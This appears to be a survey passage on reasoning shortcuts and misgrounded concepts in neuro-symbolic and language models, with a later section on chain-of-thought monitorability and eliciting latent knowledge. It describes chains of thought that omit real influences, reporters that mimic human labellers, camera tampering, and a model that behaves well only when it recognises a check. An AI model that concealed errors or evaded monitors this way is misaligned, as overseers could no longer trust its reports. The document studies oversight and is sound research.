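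When a model learns its own rules, the names of its concepts don't matter. It can label a 4 as "symbol 8" as long as its rules treat symbol 8 as a 4. Bortolotti and colleagues say that a model has the intended semantics if each learned concept matches one true concept up to renaming, and the learned rules are correct once the renaming is accounted for. A joint reasoning shortcut is a model that fits the training answers as well as possible but lacks the intended semantics because its concepts, its rules or both are wrong.

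In one example, a model must say whether the sum of two digits is odd (1) or even (0). The training pairs are (even, even), (odd, odd) and (odd, even). A model can get all three right by reading every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, then subtracting the second reading from the first. For an even digit followed by an odd one, which never occurs in training, this method gives −1 instead of 1.

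To find out whether a task allows such shortcuts, one counts the pairs of a concept mapping α and a rule table β that satisfy

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g)$$

for every true concept vector g in the training data, and subtracts the pairs with the intended semantics. If none are left, every model that reaches the maximum likelihood has the right concepts and rules. This needs the same assumptions as the theorem for fixed rules.

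Addition passes this test if the training data cover all 100 digit pairs and one network reads each digit separately. If the network read 3 and 4 as the same symbol, the rules would receive the same input for 3 + 0 and 4 + 0, which need different answers. The network therefore has to keep all ten digits distinct, and the data then determine every entry in the rule table.

If a model only has to say whether a sum is odd, it can merge 3 with 5 and still answer correctly. Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 ordinary shortcuts and about 100,000 joint ones for digits in a range they write as [0, 4]. Both numbers can be reproduced using the four digits 0 to 3, if the network may also swap the two images. For ordinary shortcuts, the rule is fixed, and 32 ways of reading the digits either keep or reverse the parity of every digit. The swap doubles this to 64. For joint shortcuts, the model also learns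 the rule, so it has to fill in a table of 16 answers, one for each pair of symbols. If it uses one symbol for even digits and another for odd digits, training determines only four of those entries, and the other twelve can take any of 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. There are 12 ways to choose the two symbols, which gives 49,152 solutions. Networks that use three or four symbols add 6,168, and the swap doubles the total to 110,640. In this reconstruction, which includes a few intended solutions, about 89% of the solutions reduce the digits to "odd" and "even".

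The experiments show the same tendency. The next table gives F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for answers, concepts and rules. The researchers scored the rules by applying them to the true digits.

| Model | Sum of two digits | Whether the sum is odd |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, rules given | 0.98 / 0.99 / – | 0.99 / 0.43 / – |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.98 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.09 / 0.54 |
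| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 / 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 0.07 / 0.52 |
| DeepProbLog, rules learned | 0.91 / 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.99 / 0.07 / 0.50 |

We would expect a concept score of 0.07 from a network that uses exactly two symbols. At best, the "even" symbol matches a single even digit and is correct one time in five, for an F1 score of 0.33. The "odd" symbol also scores 0.33, and the other eight digits score zero, so the average is 0.07. Their concept collapse, a measure of how far a model merges distinct true concepts into fewer learned ones, was 0.80, which also fits the use of two symbols out of ten.

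On a task with pictures of simple objects, the concept bottleneck model scored 0.99 for answers, 0.19 for concepts and 0.01 for rules. In all these experiments, the researchers compared the model's concepts with the datasets' own annotations, after renaming the concepts in the way most favourable to the model. None of the models used a pretrained model for its concepts, so the errors come from training on answers.

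Bortolotti and colleagues also tested how much supervision would fix the problem. They trained a concept bottleneck model on the three kinds of pairs in the example and tested it on the missing kind, an even digit followed by an odd one.

| Added to training on the answers | Answers, familiar pairs | Answers, new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Correct answers for given true digits | 0.99 | 0.01 |
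| Concept labels for every digit | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A full set of concept labels is enough when the rules are fixed. Here the model had to learn its rules, and even with a label for every digit it got most of the new pairs wrong, because training had never required its rules to handle them. By analogy, process-based supervision that checks only the premises of a language model's argument leaves its deductions unsupervised. Remedies without extra labels helped even less. Entropy terms and reconstruction improved neither concepts nor rules. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to give matching outputs for altered copies of one image, kept the model from merging digits but did not make it read them correctly.

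In their overview, Marconato and colleagues describe a similar case in text-based question answering. Jiang and Bansal (2019) studied questions that require two facts, such as which city in the Orange Free State is the birthplace of the author of *The Lord of the Rings*. A model should identify Tolkien and then look up where he was born, but it can also pick the right answer, Bloemfontein, just because the text mentions the Orange Free State next to it. Marconato and colleagues compare this to a joint shortcut with correct concepts and wrong rules, but say that nobody has yet made the connection precise.

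### Vision-language models as suppliers of concepts

Developers often want a concept bottleneck model for a task that has no concept labels. They commonly get the labels from a pretrained vision-language model. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, measured how good these labels are by comparing them with existing annotations.

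The three pretrained models tested were CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text; Grounding DINO, which locates objects that fit a description; and LLaVA-Phi3, which answers questions about images. They labelled 42 concepts in Shapes3d (computer-generated scenes), 39 in CelebA (photographs of celebrities), and 112 in CUB (photographs of birds). The table gives average precision (the share of a model's labels that are right), then recall (the share of true cases it finds).

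| Labelling model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

These errors are not reasoning shortcuts, because they were present before any model was trained on the answers. The models score worst on the simplest pictures. Debole and colleagues doubt that the models have trouble with colours and shapes in themselves, and suspect that the artificial scenes look too different from the models' training images. If so, small synthetic benchmarks can make a pretrained model look worse at recognising concepts than it is on ordinary photographs.

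The researchers then trained several bottleneck models on these labels. The next table compares three of them with a model trained on the existing annotations. It gives the F1 score for answers, then a concept score based on how well each model ranks images that have a concept above images that lack it.

| Source of concept labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing annotations | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
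| CLIP (the LF-CBM design) | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| Grounding DINO (the VLG-CBM design) | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |

Guessing usually gives 0.5 on a ranking score like this, so the many lower values are hard to interpret. Comparisons within a column are safer, and they show that good answers often come with poor concepts. On the bird photographs, a developer who chose between CLIP and Grounding DINO by answer quality would pick CLIP, which has much worse concepts.

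The CLIP-based model on Shapes3d predicts almost perfectly whether a scene contains a red pill, using concepts that mostly fail to match their names. Its concept extractor learned only from CLIP's scores, so training on the answers did not cause the wrong concepts. Only the final layer was trained on the answers, and it hid the problem by learning to predict them accurately from whatever information the bad concepts contained.

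Debole and colleagues tested for such hidden information, which they call leakage, by giving a simple classifier only the concepts least related to the answer. The true values of those concepts should predict the answer badly, so if the learned values predict it well, they must contain something beyond what the concepts' names describe. On a scale from 0 to 1, leakage was 0.64 for the CLIP-based model on Shapes3d and 0.92 for the model with Grounding DINO's labels on CelebA. Even the model trained on existing annotations had a leakage of 0.41 on CelebA. On that dataset, a classifier with all 39 learned concepts predicted a person's recorded gender better than one with all 39 true values, so the learned concepts must have included other details of the photographs.

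The theory of joint shortcuts does not fully cover this case because it treats concepts as discrete. These models pass a continuous score for each concept to the final layer, and small differences between scores can carry a lot of extra information. Restricting every concept to yes or no would remove some of that information.

The three labelling models are also weak by the standards of 2026. Debole and colleagues left out larger models because of their cost and say those might label better. Marconato and colleagues cite this study and *Bongard in Wonderland*, a 2025 study of visual puzzles by Wüst and colleagues, as evidence that pretrained models can fail to identify some basic visual concepts. Neither study shows how often the strongest current models fail in this way.

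### Symbol hallucinations

One can ask a pretrained model for the concepts in an input and run a program on its reply, instead of training on the model's labels. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with ordinary neuro-symbolic training in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*. They prompted several models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, to name the concepts, which the paper calls symbols. They also trained networks on the tasks' final answers with systems such as Scallop, which makes logic programs usable in training.

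The best prompted model beat the best trained one by 39 percentage points on CLUTRR, a set of short texts about family relationships, and by 15 points on CLEVR, a set of questions about rendered objects. It trailed the best trained model by 11 points on adding five handwritten digits, 25 points on evaluating handwritten formulas and 31 points on identifying plants from photographs of leaves.

To find out where the trained models' advantage came from, Stein and colleagues took the cases that Scallop answered correctly and the prompted Gemini model answered wrongly, and checked whether Scallop had used the true symbols. It had in 0% of these cases on CLUTRR, 14% on CLEVR and 16% on the leaves. Annotations supplied the true symbols for CLUTRR and CLEVR, and human raters judged the leaves. The researchers use the term "symbol hallucination" for cases where a network outputs symbols that do not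 appear in the input but lead the program to the right answer.

These percentages cover only cases in which the prompted model failed, so they are not error rates for Scallop's correct answers in general. Sometimes the prompted model failed because the program was incomplete. In one CLUTRR example, Gemini extracted the right family relationships, but the program could not derive the answer from them. Scallop reached the correct answer from an invented fact, that Benjamin is the son of Timothy. Whenever the true symbols lead the program to a wrong answer, a correct answer can only come from false symbols, so the 0% partly results from how the researchers selected the cases.

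Symbol hallucination is therefore broader than a reasoning shortcut. With correct rules, false concepts can at most match the training score of the intended concepts, but with faulty rules they can exceed it. The second case is worse for an overseer because feedback on answers then penalises a model for describing the input accurately.

Another difficulty with the leaf task is that the true concept may be unclear. The program identifies a plant from the edge, shape and texture of its leaf, using descriptions from a plant database. In the selected cases, raters rejected 58.8% of Scallop's edge labels, 60.0% of its shape labels and 46.7% of its texture labels, but their agreement with each other on texture was barely above chance. One photograph shows a folded leaf that looks oblong, although the species has elliptical leaves. Gemini labels it "oblong", which fits the photograph, and Scallop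 labels it "elliptical", which fits the species. Researchers have to decide whether the label should describe the photograph or the species before they can measure whether a concept is misgrounded.

Papers use the term "symbol hallucination" inconsistently. Marconato and colleagues use it for a failure of language models prompted to write concepts and programs. They cite another version of the work, *Neuro-Symbolic Programming in the Age of Foundation Models* (Stein, Naik and colleagues, 2025). In the experiments above, the models that hallucinated were the ones trained on answers.

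### Right answers after a misreading

Prompted models also misread images, but a misreading does not always lead to a wrong answer. In one CLEVR example, Scallop's network classified a large blue sphere as small, but the program did not use the sphere because the question was about something else. Gemini got the size of a cube wrong, and its answer was wrong because the question depended on that cube. It could have made the same mistake and still answered a different question correctly. Stein and colleagues selected cases in which Gemini's answer was wrong, so their percentages do not show how often it misreads an image but still answers correctly.

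A model could often answer correctly while misreading some of the objects in a picture, even without any shortcut. Suppose it misreads each object with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, and a question depends on two of six objects. If misreading either of those two always leads to a wrong answer, about 19% of the correct answers will come with at least one mistake about the other four (1 − 0.95⁴).

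These accidental misreadings are much less concerning than a shortcut. If the next question is about two of the other objects, the model will still read both correctly about 90% of the time. A model that has learned to merge large and small spheres will fail whenever their size matters. An experimenter can't distinguish the two cases by measuring only the share of correct answers that rest on a wrong concept, because that share can be the same in both. They would also need to ask new questions about the same pictures, or check whether the same concept fails in the same way across many pictures.

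### Concepts that a language model makes up

In the examples so far, people chose the concepts. Some systems let a language model choose them, which can introduce further errors. *Concept-RuleNet* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) examines systems that prompt a language model with only the name of a class to produce symbols and rules for recognising it. For basophils, a type of white blood cell, one such system produced the symbols "presence of allergic response" and "presence of allergic stimulus". Basophils play a role in allergies, but a picture of a single blood cell does not show an allergic response.

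A rule with these symbols might still classify images correctly. A vision-language model scores how strongly each symbol is present in the image. If it recognises the cell as a basophil and associates basophils with allergies, it could give "allergic response" a high score for exactly the images that show basophils. The symbol would then restate the classification instead of providing evidence for it. This mechanism is an inference, and it would be hard to notice because the explanation sounds expert and the prediction is correct.

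Concept-RuleNet tries to prevent hallucinated symbols by having a vision-language model describe some of the training images and giving these descriptions to the language model. Sinha and colleagues report that this reduces hallucinated symbols by up to 50% and improves on the accuracy of earlier neuro-symbolic systems by 5% on average across five benchmarks. The hallucinated symbols come from what the language model knows about the class, so they are present before any training on the task's answers.

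### What pretraining changes

This evidence could mean that pretraining mostly solves the grounding problem, so small networks trained from scratch are a poor guide to large models. Marconato and colleagues expect pretraining to act partly like concept labels and partly like training on many tasks at once. To match huge numbers of images with their captions, a model probably has to represent basic properties such as colour and shape separately. A network that confuses pedestrians with red lights would do badly at matching a photograph to the caption "a pedestrian crosses at a green light".

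The CLUTRR and CLEVR results support this reading. A prompted model has not adjusted its symbols to the program's answers, so a wrong symbol leads to a right answer only by luck. A correct answer from such a model is therefore better evidence that its concepts are correct than the same answer from a network trained on the task. This argument is weaker for public benchmarks because a pretrained model may have seen them. Sinha and colleagues suspect that prior exposure is why language models write surprisingly accurate symbols for some popular datasets.

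The other reading is that pretraining moves the ambiguity to places that are harder to check. The allergy symbols fit this reading, and so do the leakage results, where the concepts had familiar names and the answers were good, but the final layer relied on other information. Pretraining also gives a model associations that can compete with the intended concept, as happened with the professor's remark in the tests of label-free methods. Unlike the mappings in a digit task, the information that a continuous CLIP score might contain cannot be fully listed.

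Which reading is right probably depends on the concept. A strong pretrained model is unlikely to make the mistake of the car in the first example with common, visible things such as pedestrians. Captions provide much less information about the texture of a leaf or the features of a blood cell, so the small tasks may be a better guide for those concepts.

Stein and colleagues expect that training a pretrained model further on answers will bring back some of the problems of training from scratch, though a capable starting model should limit them. The theory suggests that this would happen when the rules are incomplete. Suppose a model already distinguishes pedestrians from red lights, and its developers train it on when to stop. If the rules are complete, its concepts already give the right answers, so training should change them little. But if human drivers in the data also stopped for fallen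 trees, which the rules do not mention, the model can match those stops only by reporting a pedestrian or a red light that is not there.

Benchmarks with recorded concepts would allow a direct test of this prediction. An experimenter could take an image model with accurate concepts, train two copies of it on answers, one under the complete rules and the other with one rule missing, and measure both copies' concepts before and after training.

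## Which results could carry over to large models

A digit classifier resembles a large language model in very few respects, but how much this matters depends on the claim. One counterexample from any model is enough to refute a claim about all models, but an estimate of how often large models fail has to come from models like them.

### Claims that one small case can settle

The network that learns from 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 is a counterexample to the claim that a model must have the right concepts if it answers enough training examples correctly under correct rules. It will remain one however large other models become. A developer can restrict the claim to pretrained models, but then has to explain what pretraining adds and show that it is enough to ensure the right concepts.

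The digit example also shows that what counts as "enough" depends on which examples are used as well as how many. A single well-chosen sum ruled out mappings that a million pictures of another sum would have left in place. For a language model, the corresponding question is whether confusing two given concepts would make it perform worse on any training task. Extending the result to language models is an inference, but it doesn't rely on anything specific to digits.

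Positive guarantees are much harder to transfer. The proof that complete addition data leave only the intended mapping assumes that the rules are fixed, that the network reads each digit separately, and that it treats all images of a digit alike. A language model working through a long document meets none of these conditions.

Tests that reuse a concept under new rules should carry over, because they need no access to the concept itself. The ambulance example exposed the car's confusion of pedestrians with red lights in this way. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on small language models with 124 million parameters. The test took problems from iGSM, a collection of synthetic school-mathematics problems, and asked about a different quantity in each. The models' written solutions still contained calculations that belonged to the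 original question. To test a large model this way, the tester has to think of a new question that depends on the suspect concept and know its answer. Passing the test rules out only the errors that the new question could reveal.

The distinction between valid inference and correct grounding also carries over, because a derivation can be valid even if its premises are false. iGSM is a close parallel in language models. Its problems record which quantities each step should use, so a program can check every step. In one problem, each manatee has 21 salivary glands and each salt marsh has 21 manatees. A step that needs the number of glands per manatee but uses the number of manatees per marsh still gets the right total, so only checking what the number refers to will catch the mistake.

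Puduppully and colleagues trained their models only on valid solutions. On the hardest test problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of these solutions passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities.

### Rates, rankings and the cost of labels

That 31.6% failure rate cannot be used to estimate the rate in other models. On problems of familiar length, the same models' correct answers almost always came with valid reasoning, so the rate depended on the test problems even when the model and type of task stayed the same. Shortcut benchmarks have the further problem that their designers often choose rules and examples that make wrong concepts possible.

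The ranking of remedies is also unlikely to carry over to large models. On MNIST-EvenOdd, combining image reconstruction with labels for two digits was the best remedy for the semantic loss but barely helped DeepProbLog. A ranking that changes between two small designs trained on the same data is a poor guide to what would work for a large model. Knowing why a remedy works may be more useful. An entropy term, for instance, helps against solutions that use too few concepts, so one can check whether a large model's errors are of that kind.

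The number of concept labels needed in small benchmarks could be too high or too low for large models. A pretrained model may already group similar images together, in which case one label could be enough for a whole concept. But the calculations showing that two labels are enough started from a fixed list of ten digits, and in open-ended reasoning nobody knows how many concepts there are to label.

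### What the benchmarks hold fixed

When the vocabulary is known, an experimenter can list every wrong mapping. No such list exists for a large model, so failing to find wrong concepts is weak evidence that there are none. People may also lack some of the relevant concepts. Until 1863, chemists took jade to be a single mineral, so a labeller would have given jadeite and nephrite the same label. If the difference had mattered, perfect agreement with the labels would not have shown whether a model distinguished the two. This problem does not arise in a digit task, because its designers built it from concepts they already had.

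When a benchmark supplies correct, explicit rules, researchers can attribute an error to grounding. A language model learns its own ways of drawing conclusions, so a bad step may come from a wrong premise, a wrong rule or both. If the rules are faulty, training on answers can reward false concepts, as with the invented family relationships in CLUTRR. Benchmarks in which the model learns its own rules are closer to how language models work, but they make it harder to tell where an error began.

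Scalable oversight is meant for work that people cannot reliably judge, but anyone can label a digit. This difference is the easiest to reduce, because experimenters can withhold or corrupt labels. The corruption should be systematic, since people's mistakes usually are. Random errors partly cancel out, but if a labeller always mistakes a certain style of 7 for a 1, a network can learn the mistake.

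The last difference is that a digit network has no aims and no knowledge of its overseer, so its errors are equally common in checked and unchecked examples. The earlier estimate that 59 random checks give a 95% chance of finding a rare error relies on this. A model that could recognise a check might behave well on all 59. Detection rates from small benchmarks are therefore probably too high for models that conceal their errors. A failure to detect errors is more informative, because a method that misses unconcealed errors will probably also miss concealed ones.

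### When the written reasoning does not drive the answer

In a neuro-symbolic predictor with fixed rules, the answer depends on the input only through the concepts, so correcting a concept corrects everything that follows from it. Many language models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning in ordinary language, before they answer. The answer need not depend on what that text states, so the steps in it may not play the same role as concepts.

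Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, decoded the internal states of nine open models after each written step to estimate when each model had settled on its answer. They compared these estimates with when the answer appeared in the text. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches they classified, the model appeared to have settled on its answer but kept writing. Replacing the text of such steps changed the accuracy of the final answers by 0.2 percentage points.

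Agreement ranged from 92% for one model on a set of knowledge questions to 4% for another on a planning task. These figures measure only timing, so a step counts as a mismatch if the model's internal state already favours an answer while the text is still deriving it, even if the derivation is sound. In a pilot study, *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (2026) also found large differences between tasks. The chain of thought had almost no influence on the answer for many question-answering items, but a moderate influence for some logic problems.

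Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested the objection that the models could have solved these problems without writing anything, so the text did not have to contribute to the answer. They looked for cases in which the model gave the answer of interest less than 1% of the time without a chain of thought. In these cases the text cannot be a justification for an answer the model already had.

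They then measured how much a given fact in the prompt influenced the answer. Write p₁ for the rate of the answer with the fact in the prompt and p₀ for the rate without it. The share of these answers that the fact must have influenced is at least

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

Suppose adding the fact to the prompt raises the rate of a diagnosis from 20% to 50%. The fact must then have influenced at least 60% of those diagnoses. If only 15% of the chains mention its influence, the monitorability score is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25. A score below 1 is a failure. The bound assumes that without the fact's influence, the model would give the diagnosis no more often than when the fact is absent from the prompt. The bound applies to a collection of responses and cannot identify which ones the fact influenced.

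On a difficult medical task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses that required a chain of thought, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The chains almost never mentioned either influence. Bürger and colleagues suggest this is because a model may need written steps for only part of the diagnosis. For example, it may need them to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but then take the patient's age into account in a single pass through the network.

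They expect monitoring to become reliable when the property being monitored itself requires many consecutive steps. Earlier experiments by Emmons and colleagues, which probably met this condition, found almost perfect monitorability. This is little reassurance about misgrounded concepts, because a model with vision can classify a pedestrian as a red light without writing anything, and its chain of thought may then begin with the false premise. This application to grounding is an inference, but it suggests that wrong concepts are among the errors a chain of thought is least likely to reveal.

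Other evidence is more favourable. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, studied how information flows inside models solving multi-step arithmetic problems and concluded that the written steps reflect how the models reach their answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents misleading chains of thought on ordinary prompts but describes them as rare. It recommends using chains of thought to flag unreliable outputs rather than to certify good ones.

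In process-based supervision of a large model, labels on written steps might improve the writing without changing how the model reaches its answer. Concept labels for a predictor with fixed rules do not carry this risk, so experiments on such predictors miss an important way that process-based supervision can fail. Concept bottleneck models are a partial substitute because their final layer can use information that the concepts' names do not describe. Researchers can use them to study what happens when an answer depends on more than the stated reasons.

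### Two reporters with the same training score

The problem of several solutions fitting the same feedback also appears in alignment research. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after a series of actions. Some actions keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it and make the camera show a diamond anyway. To forecast the video accurately, the predictor presumably has to represent which of these will happen. The goal is to train another component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there by using the predictor's internal computation.

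They can only train the reporter on cases that people are able to judge. Two very different reporters would do equally well on these:

- The direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into words.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

The two disagree only when the video would fool a person, and the training data contain no correctly labelled examples of such cases. If the labellers make mistakes, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces those mistakes.

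Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to improve the data. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels what really happened. In another, AI assistants first help that person understand the world better. For each proposal, they describe a reporter that fits the new data but still fails when the AI system exploits something the labeller does not understand. Improving the data in these ways resembles adding sums to a digit task, except that no equivalent of 2 + 2 = 4 is known.

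Small counterexamples are relevant to this kind of work because the researchers reason from worst cases. One researcher proposes a training strategy, another looks for a situation in which it could fail, and a single plausible failure is enough to reject it. Christiano and colleagues use this strict standard because they worry that a method that works for human-level AI could break down soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another.

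Their own example is also highly simplified. They assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a set of variables connected by probabilities. They answer the objection that this is unrealistic by arguing that a real model would probably use similar reasoning for some purposes, and that it would be strange if a reporter that works for realistic models failed on this simple one. They expect the messiness of real models to make the problem harder, if anything.

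This expectation is less convincing for reasoning shortcuts. Pretraining seems to teach models to distinguish common visible things, so a remedy that fails on a network trained from scratch might still work on a pretrained one. Whether failure on digits should rule out a method therefore depends partly on the goal. It should if the goal is a guarantee for all future systems, but if the goal is a useful method for current models, it may be enough to know why pretrained models avoid that failure.

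Digit tasks also lack one part of the diamond problem. Christiano and colleagues require a counterexample to show that the model understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer and contains the information needed to recognize that the answer is wrong. A network that merges 3 and 5 may contain no information that distinguishes them. An experimenter could supply that information by training a network on labels for all ten digits, freezing it, and then training a small reporter on sums alone. The experiment would then test whether the reporter learns to use the correct information in the network.

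An argument from mathematical logic describes the difficulty more generally. In logic, an interpretation assigns a meaning to each term in a set of sentences, which makes each sentence true or false. Every consistent set of sentences is true under at least one interpretation, and usually under many. If training rewards a reporter for finding an interpretation of the predictor's internal states that makes the teacher's answers true, the reporter may use "diamond" for some internal quantity that has nothing to do with diamonds. The 60 mappings in the two-sum task are a small example, because each is an interpretation of "2", "3", "4" and "5" that makes both sums true.

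More data can eliminate wrong interpretations unless the symmetry between them and the right one is exact. In the digit tasks, two more sums eliminated all the wrong mappings, but for the counter that rolls over from 9 to 0, ten interpretations remain however many photographs there are. Exact symmetry may be rare in practice, because few things in the physical world have exactly the same structure. However, additional answers would not eliminate a reporter that first predicts the teacher's answer and then constructs an interpretation that makes it true. A digit network could not do this because it has no model of a teacher.

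The remedy proposed with this argument is to train the reporter on the judgements of experts who study the predictor's internal mechanisms, and to track each concept from when it first forms during training. Small networks would be convenient for trying this because the experimenter knows the true concepts and can save the network at every stage of training.

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a different approach, which is to detect when a model produces a familiar output through an unfamiliar mechanism. This is meant to distinguish a forecast that the diamond will stay from a forecast that someone will tamper with the camera. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes such detection as a tool for determining whether outputs look good "for the right reasons". A reasoning shortcut would be hard to detect this way. The car confuses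 pedestrians with red lights throughout training, so the wrong mechanism is the normal one and nothing unusual happens when the car uses it again. This is also an inference that someone could test on a small benchmark.

### How a small task can mislead

People can also read too much into a small system's behaviour, as happened with iGSM. Ye and colleagues, who created it, found that their models solved problems longer than those in training and wrote solutions without unnecessary steps. They took these results, along with measurements of the models' internal states, as evidence that the models had learned to reason and plan.

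Puduppully and colleagues trained similar models on valid solutions that did contain unnecessary steps, and these models wrote unnecessary steps too. The concise solutions in the original work could therefore reflect the style of the training data rather than planning. In another experiment, they paired each training problem with the solution to an unrelated one. These models never wrote a valid solution but still answered 82% of problems of familiar length correctly. Most of these problems were short. On problems with fifteen operations, accuracy was 20%, not far above the 15% a model would get by always answering 0.

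Lightly shuffling the training solutions affected the answers even less. On problems with twenty operations, five more than in training, accuracy was 83.9% for the model trained on shuffled solutions and 83.3% for the one trained on clean solutions, although none of the solutions written by the model trained on shuffled text passed the checks. Puduppully and colleagues caution that a model that writes invalid text may still have done useful reasoning internally. But their results show that text can help a model reach the answer without being a valid derivation of it.

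This history supports the objection that small tasks encourage exaggerated conclusions. A good reply is that the correction came from the same small task. The researchers could check every step with a program and train new models on altered solutions with little compute. They could not have done this so precisely with ordinary mathematics problems and a commercial model. The conclusion about planning had relied on what the solutions looked like, whereas the later experiments changed a possible cause and measured the effect.

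A simple dataset can also make success look easier than it is for label-free methods. Canavan and colleagues argue that evaluations of these methods have been too optimistic because the usual datasets have balanced labels, include only questions the model can answer, and contain no feature more salient than truth. Digit images have much the same advantages, since each has a clear answer, the digits are about equally common, and the images contain little else. Success on them is therefore weak evidence that a label-free method would work on messier data, but failure is a serious warning that it would not.

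### Other testbeds with a known truth

Several other testbeds let researchers check an overseer's verdict against a recorded ground truth. Quirky language models are finetuned to make systematic errors when a certain name appears in the prompt. With a different name, the same model answers correctly, which is good evidence that it contains the information it fails to report. Measurement-tampering datasets are closer to the diamond example. They describe situations with several measurements of an outcome, and in some of these situations, tampering makes every measurement falsely indicate that the outcome occurred.

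*FindTheFlaws* uses more realistic material, with expert annotations on solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Models get one score for judging whether a solution is right or flawed and another for identifying the actual error. The first score alone would not show that an overseer had rejected a bad solution for a bad reason. The dataset focuses on errors serious enough to cause a wrong conclusion, so it mostly leaves out right answers based on wrong steps. An exception is a set of arguments about computer programs that give the correct verdict on whether a program is right or wrong but don't identify its real errors.

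*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, offers nine tasks in which reading a model's reasoning is not enough to answer a question about its behaviour. Human reviewers and strong language models often did no better than chance, and none of the alternative methods was best on all tasks. In an earlier write-up of the testbed, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues explained how they determined the correct answers for one task, predicting whether a model is about to stop reasoning. They ran the model 50 times from the same point and kept only cases where at least 45 runs agreed. They also balanced the length of the texts, because a method could otherwise succeed by guessing that long passages are nearly finished.

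On problems unlike those used for tuning, the language-model monitors predicted an imminent stop in at least 93% of cases, although a stop was imminent in only 50%. Classifiers trained on the model's internal states did much better, so those states contained information that the monitors failed to detect in the text.

| Testbed | What the experimenter knows or controls | Main limitation for studying wrong concepts |
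|---|---|---|
| Quirky language models | When the model errs, and that it can answer correctly | Researchers plant the errors |
| Measurement-tampering datasets | The real outcome behind misleading measurements | Designers write the forms of tampering |
| *FindTheFlaws* | The error in each flawed solution, according to experts | Few right answers with wrong reasons |
| *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* | The model's behaviour, in some tasks over repeated runs | No record of the true reasoning |
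| Neuro-symbolic shortcut benchmarks | The true concepts, the rules and, in small tasks, every wrong mapping | No natural-language reasoning and little prior knowledge |

Only the last of these lets an experimenter calculate in advance which errors a given kind of feedback can detect. The others are better for testing whether a method works on language models.

### A sketch of an overseer experiment

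For illustration, an experimenter could use that advantage with MNIST-EvenOdd (also called MNAdd-EvenOdd), where 35 wrong mappings fit the 16 training pairs. The experimenter would prepare some networks that read the digits correctly and others that do not, then hide the concept labels. Overseers, either people or AI models, would see a sample of one network's outputs and estimate the probability that its concepts are misgrounded. The experimenter would then check their estimates against the hidden labels.

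Two kinds of misgrounded network would be especially useful. The first reads every digit as 3, 5 or 7, an error that arose without being planted in experiments by Marconato and colleagues. The second reads each digit from 0 to 4 as five higher and each digit from 5 to 9 as five lower. Every training pair has one digit from each range, so the errors cancel. For example, the network reads 0 and 6 as 5 and 1, which still add up to 6. The experimenter would probably have to plant this error by training on altered labels.

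The next table lists the evidence of misgrounding available to an overseer who can read digits and add. The explanations are statements such as "the digits are 5 and 1, so the sum is 6".

| Material shown | Network that uses 3, 5 and 7 | Network that is off by five |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | None | None |
| Answers and explanations | Only three digits ever appear | None |
| Answers and images | None | None |
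| Answers, explanations and images | Every digit is wrong | Every digit is wrong |
| Answers and images for the 84 new pairs | 76 sums are wrong | 50 sums are wrong |

The second network's explanations give no evidence that its concepts are wrong, because it turns each training pair into another training pair. It reads 0 and 6 as 5 and 1, and 5 and 1 as 0 and 6. If all 16 pairs are equally common, its explanations have the same distribution as those of a correct network, so no number of them would reveal the error. This condition is a useful control because overseers who do better than chance in it must be using some other clue, such as a difference in accuracy or confidence between the networks.

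An overseer with both the images and the explanations could find the error from a single example, which makes that condition too easy for comparing methods. The experimenter could make it harder by blurring the images or using an AI overseer that misreads a known share of digits. Overseers should also have to name the digits they think the network misreads, so that a lucky guess does not count as a correct diagnosis. In the last condition, three different new pairs chosen at random would reveal at least one wrong sum from the second network about 94% of the time, without explanations.

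The experimenter should record confidence as well as accuracy, particularly for overseers who see explanations without images. For the network that is off by five, the explanations cannot improve these overseers' accuracy, but we don't know whether reading a series of valid derivations would make them more confident that the concepts are right.
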